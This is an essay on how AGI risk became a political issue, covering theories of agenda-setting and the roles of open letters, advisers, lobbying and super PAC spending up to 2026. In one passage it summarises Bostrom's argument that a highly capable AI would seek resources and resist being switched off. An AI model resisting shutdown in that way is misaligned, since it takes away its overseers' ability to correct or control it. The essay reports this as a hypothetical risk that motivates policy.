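# How AGI became a political issue: elite and public attention, hearings, summits and the Overton window

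## What the Overton window is, and how a problem gets onto the political agenda

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. For decades only a few researchers and writers argued that superintelligence might pose such a risk. By late 2026 legislators were holding hearings about it, governments had met at summits, and pollsters were asking the public about it.

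Commentators often describe a change like this as a move in the Overton window. The phrase is useful, but it covers less than people tend to assume. Older, less famous theories about how governments and publics pay attention are needed to explain most of the change.

### The Overton window

Joseph Overton worked out the idea in the mid-1990s to deal with a fundraising problem at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan where he was senior vice president. Prospective donors wanted to know why they should support an organisation with no power to change anything when they could give to political campaigns instead. According to the Mackinac Center, Overton replied that politicians have less freedom than donors suppose, because they can pass laws only within the narrow range that the public will accept. After he died in 2003, his colleagues built a presentation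 around the theory and gave it his name, according to Lehman (2009), the Center's president at the time.

The Overton window applies to one field of policy at a time, with every option lined up along a single scale. The Mackinac Center uses schooling as an example. At one end the federal government educates every child, and at the other government has no part in education. Virtually no politician endorses either. The window is the stretch in between that politicians do champion, which includes tax-funded school districts, charter schools and regulated private schools. It can slide, widen or narrow. The United States once banned alcohol by federal law, and today almost nobody in office would propose such a ban. Politicians occasionally move the window by endorsing something outside it, but the Center thinks this is rare and that the window mostly follows slow changes in values and norms. On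 this view, politicians are followers more than leaders, and anyone with an idea outside the window should start by persuading the rest of society.

The Center acknowledges that the model leaves out much of politics, and those omissions matter a good deal for AGI. The window describes which policies are acceptable at a given moment. The model includes no cause of change except that values evolve, which doesn't explain why they changed in a particular direction or in a particular year. Saying that new AI bills appeared because "the window opened" therefore restates that such bills became acceptable without explaining why.

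Measuring the window is harder still. The obvious evidence for where it lies is what politicians endorse, but using that evidence is circular because the window is supposed to explain what they endorse. Opinion polls don't solve the problem, because the Center itself writes that politicians are bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of it". We would therefore need to measure politicians' beliefs about the public, which may be wrong. The window also assumes that policies fall on a single scale. Schooling policies can be ordered from more government to less, but there is no such order for a licence requirement for large AI models, a ban on selling advanced chips to China and a rule making companies liable for what chatbots tell children. A legislator can champion one of these while denouncing another.

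A shift in the window also does not show that the belief behind it is true. The Center's own examples are the low early estimates of Medicare's cost, which probably helped create the programme, and the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which helped build support for a war.

### Belief, salience and acceptability

The Overton window concerns only the acceptability of political positions, which is distinct from what voters believe and from salience, meaning how they rank an issue against others. A voter might tell a pollster that advanced AI could one day escape human control, but then list prices, housing and crime as the country's most important problems and never mention AI. Neither answer determines whether the same voter would consider a senator who wanted to halt the training of larger models too extreme for office.

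All combinations of the three occur. A policy can be politically safe, as supporting better weather buoys is for most senators, and still get no attention for years. A belief can be nearly universal but have no political effect because nobody votes on it. An issue can also be highly salient while every serious remedy remains politically unacceptable. So a poll that finds most people worried about AI is weak evidence of whether a legislature will act. The theories below are mainly about attention, and they differ on what makes it rise and whether it lasts.

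### Cycles and crowded arenas

The economist Anthony Downs thought that American attention to domestic problems followed a regular course that had little to do with changes in the problems themselves. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. He was writing about pollution, soon after the first Earth Day (Gupta, 2015).

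In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are often worse at this point than they will be later. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, the public notices the problem, frequently after a dramatic series of events, and becomes confident that society can fix it soon. In the third stage, people realise that a real solution would take a lot of money and demand sacrifices, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit people, often millions of them. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which people keep buying because it gets them where they want to go. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people lose heart, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored. By then, another issue has usually entered the second stage. In the last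 stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

An issue in this limbo is still in a better position than when it began, because governments created agencies and programmes while interest was high, and these tend to survive. Downs cites the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlived the excitement over the War on Poverty. Peters and Hogwood (1985) provide some outside support for this part of the theory. They compared public concern with the activity of US federal organisations and found that activity in a field peaked with public concern or just after it.

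Downs did not think every issue goes through the cycle. The candidates are problems that hurt only a minority (usually under 15 percent of the population, he thought), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not stay exciting.

Downs follows one issue at a time and brings in competing issues only near the end, whereas the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) start with the competition. They treated public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in several "public arenas", each with a finite carrying capacity. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* draws from their article the examples of a newspaper's limited column space, the limited number of hearings a congressional committee can hold, and the limited money a foundation can give away. If a committee has room for forty hearings a year, a forty-first topic gets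 in only by displacing another.

Because the arenas are linked, success in one leads to success in others. Press coverage prompts a hearing, and the hearing gives reporters something to cover. An issue can also disappear from view because a war or a recession takes its place, even if nobody has changed their mind about it. To keep attention, a problem needs fresh drama, which its promoters supply by redefining it. Hilgartner and Bosk therefore expected waves of competing definitions of the same problem.

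### Streams, windows and events

Neither account explains much about how attention turns into a proposal that somebody votes on. John Kingdon, a political scientist, worked that out from interviews with people in US health and transport policy, published in 1984. He started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move independently and meet partly by chance. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) covers the theory and its critics.

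Kingdon described three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should address, because an indicator such as the crime rate has moved, an existing programme is failing, or a crisis has occurred. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, many of them long before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. The streams run mostly independently, but they may come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. A policy entrepreneur, someone who has invested time, money or reputation in a proposal, then ties it to a current problem before the window closes. On this view, we can infer little about a proposal's quality from how long it has waited, and a crisis may pass without result if no proposal has been drafted.

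A proposal can reach the agenda without being adopted. Herweg and colleagues, in a 2015 revision of the theory that Signé reviews, split the window in two. The agenda window produces a proposal, and in the decision window vetoes, party discipline and vote counts determine whether it is adopted. The theory is also so flexible that an analyst can use its three streams and an entrepreneur to explain almost any outcome after the fact, and later scholars have had to add measurable indicators to make it testable.

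Kingdon described the public's role rather vaguely, as "mood". Schiff's 2024 study, which Signé also reviews, examined that role for AI and found that attention in Congress followed attention on social media, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. Congress did not follow public discussion of AI's ethics, even though legislators were themselves increasingly talking about ethics. Officials seem to respond to public attention when it suits what they already care about.

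Kingdon listed "focusing events" among the things that open policy windows. He used the term loosely, for disasters and crises, symbols that suddenly catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "potential focusing event" more narrowly, as one that is rare and harmful, strikes a particular place or community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects have played out. Birkland looked at the two years after each event.

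A disaster's political effect depends on more than its size. Birkland's *After Disaster* recounts how the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less effect. People could see the spill's damage on television, but the harm at Three Mile Island was intangible, and the two sides on nuclear power were already entrenched.

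Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, partly retracted his earlier view. He had assumed that an event with a definite time and place makes the underlying problem clearer. He now argued that large events become symbols, to which each side can attach the meaning that suits it. After a disaster, one side rushes to present its preferred policy as the response, while the other stalls in the hope that the debate will shift from alarm to costs, or from Downs's second stage to his third.

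### Many tiny changes and a few huge ones

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones approached the question quantitatively. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. They attribute this partly to policy monopolies, in which a settled group of insiders controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Change comes when outsiders break that control, sometimes by taking the issue from a national legislature to a friendlier venue, such as the states or the courts.

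The measure is the percentage change in a topic's share of some government activity from one year to the next. If a topic fills 2 percent of congressional hearings one year and 3 percent the next, the change is plus 50 percent. Researchers calculate this for every topic and every pair of consecutive years, then look at the distribution of the changes.

An invented case shows why the shape is informative. Suppose a problem gets 100 hours of committee time and is slowly growing worse, so that it deserves 4 more hours in the first year, then a further 6, 5, 3, 7, 5, 4 and 6 in the years after. A legislature that responded in proportion would go to 104 hours, then 110, then 115, and reach 140 in the eighth year, with every yearly change between 2.6 and 5.9 percent. A second legislature does nothing until the shortfall exceeds 30 hours. It stays at 100 hours for six years, jumps 34 percent to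 134 in the seventh, when the shortfall reaches 34, and then holds steady again. The jump came from the backlog, so an observer looking for a special cause in the seventh year would not find one. That year added only 4 hours to the shortfall, which is less than the average.

Now pool 1,000 such changes across many topics, some going up and some down. With invented figures again, and with about the same overall spread in each column, the two kinds of legislature might produce this:

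| Size of yearly change, up or down | Proportional response | Threshold response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 383 | 870 |
| 5% to 20% | 571 | 50 |
| 20% to 30% | 43 | 20 |
| Over 30% | 3 | 60 |

The first column is a bell curve. Compared with it, the second has far more tiny changes, hardly any moderate ones, and twenty times as many huge ones, a shape statisticians call leptokurtic. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compare the process to an earthquake. Friction holds the plates still while pressure builds, so the quake's violence reflects the accumulated pressure, not a sudden push.

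Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, use the central limit theorem to explain why proportional response should give a bell curve even though wars and financial crises are irregular. By that theorem, the sum of enough independent influences, none of which dominates, is close to a bell curve whatever the shape of the parts. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, distorted each indicator in a different way and added them up. The total had a kurtosis, a number that reflects how peaked and fat-tailed a distribution is, of 2.94, against 3.0 for a perfect bell curve. When they gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, as though officials had fixed on one sign of trouble and nearly ignored the rest, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Real US budget changes from 1947 to 2003 also have a peaked, fat-tailed shape.

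Their example of how such weights shift is the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where officials had plenty of information about problems but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

Baumgartner and colleagues also tested whether the lurching gets worse at stages where action is harder, using records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Their preferred index rises with the amount of lurching and is about 0.12 for a bell curve. For the United States it is 0.21 for bills introduced in the House, 0.33 for House hearings, 0.27 for Senate hearings, 0.25 for statutes and 0.54 for total federal spending. All of these are above the bell-curve value, and spending is far above the rest. But statutes score slightly lower than hearings, although passing a law is surely harder than holding a hearing. The American figures are therefore much better evidence that budgets differ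 from the other stages than that lurching increases steadily from one stage to the next.

The shape alone doesn't establish a threshold, because other processes can produce it. The simulation with one dominant indicator gave the same pattern without a legislature. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, describe another route, cascading, in which actors copy one another until attention surges. Segal and Baumgartner (2024), in *How budgets change*, observe that nearly all tests on budgets pool the yearly changes and so lose their order. Pooled changes can show that leaps are common, but not what came before any particular leap.

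### When the main harm has not happened

All these theories developed around harms that people could already point to, such as smog, oil spills and crime. AGI is what DeLeo, in *Anticipatory Policymaking*, calls an anticipatory problem, one that worries people now because it could cause a catastrophe in the future. His cases are nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming. According to a Bentley University account of his work, policymakers often wait for a focusing event before they act on such problems.

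Birkland's theory gives the least hope that AGI risk will reach the agenda in time. It requires a focusing event to involve harm, and if that harm is human extinction, waiting for it is useless. Smaller accidents could take its place only if people saw them as examples of the greater danger, and the ambiguity Birkland described lets opponents call each one an ordinary software failure. Kingdon's broader definition also covers symbols and personal experience. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was not a disaster, but it could serve as a symbol, and it gave legislators personal experience of the technology. Kingdon thought such symbols catch on when they capture something people already vaguely sense. His problem stream would still lack its usual indicator, because there are no casualty figures to track. The politics stream would probably matter more, through an election or fear of a rival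 country, and would probably produce results only where somebody had a proposal ready.

Downs would predict a long first stage in which experts worry and the public is indifferent, then sharp alarm, then a fade. AI fits his conditions fairly well. Its benefits are visible and widely shared, and restraint would bring immediate losses, while its benefit would be a catastrophe that doesn't occur. An existential catastrophe would strike everybody and not just a minority, but his reasoning depends on suffering that people feel, and nobody has yet suffered from this. Hilgartner and Bosk would also expect attention to fade unless promoters keep finding new drama. They would expect the issue to be recast to hold attention, so that a warning about extinction comes back as a warning about jobs, children or national security.

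Under punctuated equilibrium, by contrast, governments should underreact for years after the alarm and then overreact, at a date nobody can predict. It takes less to trigger a reaction when the issue can be linked to one already on the agenda, and more during a war or an economic crisis. Afterwards attention should fall more slowly than it rose, because new offices and budget lines sustain it. Downs also allowed for surviving institutions, but he emphasized public boredom. The two accounts differ most clearly on what officials do once the public has stopped paying attention.

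### Timeline, 1965 to December 2026

- **1965:** The British mathematician I. J. Good writes that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines.
- **July 2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the argument to a wide readership.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
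- **May 2023:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in the US Senate, and AI scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models.
- **February 2025:** The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
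- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.
- **September 2026:** AI companies and President Trump sign voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **December 2026:** The White House says that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

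## How scientists, open letters and organised advocates brought the risk to officials

Officials had no casualty figures for the risk of losing control of AI, so those who took it seriously relied largely on other people's judgment. Some relied on scientists who had signed public warnings, and others on advisers, fellows and think tanks, often donor-funded, who were available when officials needed the subject explained.

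### Borrowed credibility

Officials usually can't evaluate the argument that machines might wipe out humanity, and neither can most journalists, but they can see who else believes it. A senator who repeats the idea before any prominent scientist has endorsed it risks looking like a crank. Once one has, the senator is quoting an expert and any embarrassment falls on the expert, even if the argument hasn't improved.

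Scientists face the same problem with their own colleagues. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of situation in 1978, with riots as his main example. Suppose 100 researchers share a worry, but each needs a different number of colleagues to voice it first. One will speak alone, one will speak after one colleague has, one after two, and so on up to 99. All 100 eventually speak. But if the researcher who needed one colleague to go first needed two instead, only the first would speak, even though all 100 still shared the worry. A sudden increase in signatures is therefore weak evidence that many experts have just changed their minds.

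I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it stayed docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good was a respected statistician, but he wrote alone and did not ask any government to act, so officials had nothing to respond to.

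Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, made a book-length case for the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, so people would need to solve the problem of control before they built one. He too wrote under his name alone, and he mostly asked for research and caution. His readers did more than the book itself to make the subject respectable. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which gave newspapers a reason to cover a philosophy book.

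In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction or demand anything of governments, which helps explain why so many working AI researchers were willing to sign it. The Obama administration considered superintelligence in a report on AI published in October 2016. It accepted the prevailing expert view that general AI was at least decades away, and on that basis concluded that such worries should have little effect on current policy.

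The institute's letter of March 2023 was far more specific. Its signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did Russell and Musk, who was setting up his own AI company that month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. No government imposed a pause. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its more alarmist passages, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit. In Washington, a reporter drew laughter by asking the White House press secretary about a prediction that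 everyone on Earth would die, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted AI development shut down.

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed either. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He was hard to dismiss because he had helped to invent the methods he was criticising and was giving up a job to criticise them. He gave officials no particular policy to act on, but on 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

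Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, and this time so did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Critics suspected the three executives of having commercial reasons. Another signatory was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Sunak said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and the following week he announced an international summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers that June as in a panic, with lawmakers only beginning to work out a response to chatbots. In September, less than six months after the laughter in the White House briefing room,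 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament.

The more precisely a text set out what governments should do, the fewer people with power over AI signed it. The heads of the leading companies could endorse research or a ranking of priorities, but they did not endorse a moratorium on their own work. In Kingdon's terms, the statement of May 2023 gave officials a problem they could safely mention but no proposal to attach to it.

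The timing fits the idea of borrowed credibility but doesn't prove it. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the pause letter drew wide coverage, and millions of people, including some legislators, were trying ChatGPT. Sunak's office had also used the phrase "existential threats" before the one-sentence statement was published. The executives he met in private may have given him more confidence than any public list of names did.

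### Who wrote the opinion pieces in Sweden

Newspaper opinion pages give a broader view of who brought the subject into public debate than open letters, which mostly show who the organisers managed to recruit. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a Swedish press archive for opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, read them all, and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three coders, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, divided the articles among themselves and labelled each by whether its core argument concerned a long-term risk (hypothetical or existential), a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem) or no risk.

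| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Industry and academic | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| NGO | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The totals here are sums of the table's cells. Bruinsma and colleagues print different totals for the last four groups (15, 4, 10 and 14), so a few articles are in the wrong place. On either count, academics wrote more than twice as many articles as politicians, and no politician wrote about long-term risk. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the additional articles were about short-term risk. The researchers conclude that an academic elite is steering the debate, which they regard as a change for Sweden, where voters had followed the parties' lead on computers and robots in the 1980s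 and 1990s.

"Steering" is too strong for this evidence. The study covers who published, and academics may well write more opinion pieces than politicians on any technical subject. It does not compare this issue with another, or test whether ministers or voters took up what the professors wrote. Because the coders split the articles between them, the paper does not measure how often two readers would have agreed on a label as vague as "long-term". One of the researchers had co-written two of the 74 articles, though the other coders handled those.

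Computer scientists were the largest academic group, but none of them wrote a piece about long-term risk. Those pieces came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote all four from mathematics. In Sweden, at least, a few persistent people made the argument about existential risk, while most of their academic colleagues wrote about other things.

### Why Congress takes advice from whoever offers it

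Open letters can get a subject mentioned, but officials still need someone to write policy advice. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him having been told only that their boss "wants to do something on AI." Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* explains why they have to look outside. The US Congress writes its own laws, whereas civil servants develop much of the policy in a parliamentary system, and members of Congress and their staff are rarely specialists in science or technology.

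Congress once had its own specialists in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced roughly 750 reports in its 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end, about $45 million in today's money. It was valuable partly because members of both parties decided which questions to ask and no company or donor paid for the answers.

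Some of the work continued. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent office and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. An American office might have been just as quick, but it might not have endorsed the warnings about extinction, given what the White House experts had concluded in 2016.

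Without such an office, a congressional staffer can turn to companies, which know the most about AI and have the most to gain from the rules, or to think tanks and fellows with outside funding. In October 2023 Politico reported on one large source of that funding, Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings, including that the foundation was covering the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running the Senate's inquiry into AI with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed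 licences for AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The practice is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work in Congress and the federal government.

Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to get started, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many rank AI among the gravest risks. The Horizon Fellowship trains people, helps them find a host in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank, and pays them to work there full-time on policy for one to two years.

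Horizon presents this as a public service. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), a profile that includes an interview with Horizon's founder, Remco Zwetsloot, says Horizon aims to build a pipeline of public servants who understand technology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to encourage donations, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Admirers can take that record as proof that the programme fills a real gap, while a critic would point out that it also lets the funder's influence outlast the grant.

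Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress borrows people it could hire. Voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

### Sunak's advisers

Concern about AI risk reached government more directly in Britain, because so much depended on the prime minister. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Sunak set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Hogarth had backed more than 40 start-ups, according to ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* Matt Clifford, another investor, became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's representative for the summit.

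That September, Politico described how "Silicon Valley doomers" were influencing Sunak's plans. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) then listed ties to AI companies and their funders. Clifford had co-founded a company whose investors included Hassabis. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the taskforce, had been working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. At the time, he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director. Bengio, also a member, ran an institute that had received millions of dollars from Google. The government department responsible did not answer questions about conflicts of interest.

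Clifford and Bengio had ties to companies that sell AI, while Christiano also had ties to a foundation that feared it. Byline Times treats all these ties as one influence and does not identify a decision that any of them changed. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) addressed the worry about industry in its first progress report, arguing that a neutral body had to test advanced models because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Clifford rejected the idea that the government cared only about distant dangers, telling a committee of the UK Parliament that bias, misinformation and interference in elections were matters of safety too.

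While bringing in new advisers, the government also dismissed an independent board of eight experts shortly before the summit, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The board had once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. Sunak meanwhile pressed other countries to state jointly that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and outlived his government, much as Downs would have expected. Time's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes its researchers looking for dangers in AI models without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

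Hassabis still had access to ministers after Sunak left office, though it served a different purpose. The New Statesman reports that he was the guest at the November 2024 cabinet meeting where Keir Starmer's ministers agreed on their commitment to AI. They were struggling with budget cuts at the time.

In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute also funded a forum on AGI inside the US Capitol for about 80 people, including Lieu and another Democratic congressman, Bill Foster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), written by the organisers, reports that participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security and global stability. The organisers had picked the participants, and the meeting's rules kept secret who said what, so the agreement is weak evidence of opinion in Washington. But the event gave two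 members of Congress a respectable occasion to discuss loss of control.

### The industry organises

By 2024 the sceptics were running their own campaign. Politico reported that IBM and Meta were leading a loose alliance that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members told legislators that AI was a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

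Some of their listeners did become less receptive. Lieu had once said that AI "freaked" him out, and he had signed the extinction statement. By then he was co-chairing the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that being scared of advanced models was not enough. He would need to know what harm he was trying to stop before he legislated. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, and called licences for advanced models "the wrong path". It is hard to know how much of this was due to lobbying. Lieu's question was fair, and the one-sentence statement he had signed contained no answer to it. The shift was not permanent. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of nearly 270 pages for governing advanced models.

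The companies spend far more on lobbying than the fellowships cost. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on tax and antitrust, so only part of the money concerned AI.

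### Election money

In August 2025 the opponents of strict regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $25 million to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100 million to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The network backs candidates who want a single federal framework for AI instead of separate state laws. According to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it was modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 super PAC, which punished hostile candidates and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

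A rival network, Public First, which favours tighter rules, appeared a few months later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, more than three times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying the year before. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* notes that federal contractors cannot give directly to super PACs, and that Public First Action funds two super PACs. The operation first supported two Republicans: Marsha Blackburn, who had helped block an attempt to override state AI laws, and Pete Ricketts, who supports export controls. Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred the use of its money on elections. This condition may matter less than it appears to, because a group whose other bills are paid can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

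Much of the advertising has little to do with AI, but it still earns politicians' gratitude. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad, from Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, praised a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican, whom the network also backed, a "MAGA warrior".

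Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had written the state's AI safety law, made AI central to his campaign for Congress. Three quarters of his donations came from outside the state, many from wealthy people worried about AI safety. Leading the Future had bought $5.7 million of advertising against him by June, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's*. He lost the Democratic primary that month.

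Sledge analysed the two networks' spending using federal election filings and independent ratings of how close each race was. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, to support or oppose Bores. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they spent only $8.5 million before the general election. Just 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Lack of money does not explain this, since Leading the Future still reported $34 million in hand, according to the summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

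The campaign-finance experts and industry observers Sledge interviewed think the networks stepped back because they had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but the advantages of spending in safe seats explain part of the pattern. The primary in a safe seat decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so outside money has more influence there. Leading the Future was already choosing reliably Republican districts in the spring, before any retreat. The Bores race also inflates the primary total, but it doesn't account for the whole drop. Without it, the networks still spent $29.4 million on primaries, more than three times the later figure.

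The effect of the money on results is harder to establish. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, but the candidate Leading the Future had picked in Montana already had Donald Trump's endorsement. Transformer predicted in February that a defeat for Bores would make other Democrats more afraid of regulating AI. But by October, according to The Intercept, candidates in the general election were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety. Bores said the spending against him had "served to elevate the issue".

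### Ordinary advocacy or a small network

Some people see this as ordinary advocacy. Groups with a cause have always written letters, paid for experts and courted ministers, and by most measures the people worried about AI are the weaker side. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies on AI risk, cites a count of the European Commission's senior-level meetings on AI in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The essay puts the whole field of AI safety governance at roughly 500 people, about a fifth of them advocates, whereas the UN's climate body has admitted 3,907 organisations as observers. Its author has an obvious interest in making the field look small, and says so. The meeting counts come from a separate watchdog, Corporate Europe Observatory, but they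 don't show whether the meetings changed officials' minds.

According to the same essay, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. It describes this growth as doubling every five and a half months. But growth from about five to 40 is three doublings in more than three years, or roughly one a year, so the faster rate can apply only to a recent period. More than nine in ten members have not publicly discussed either subject.

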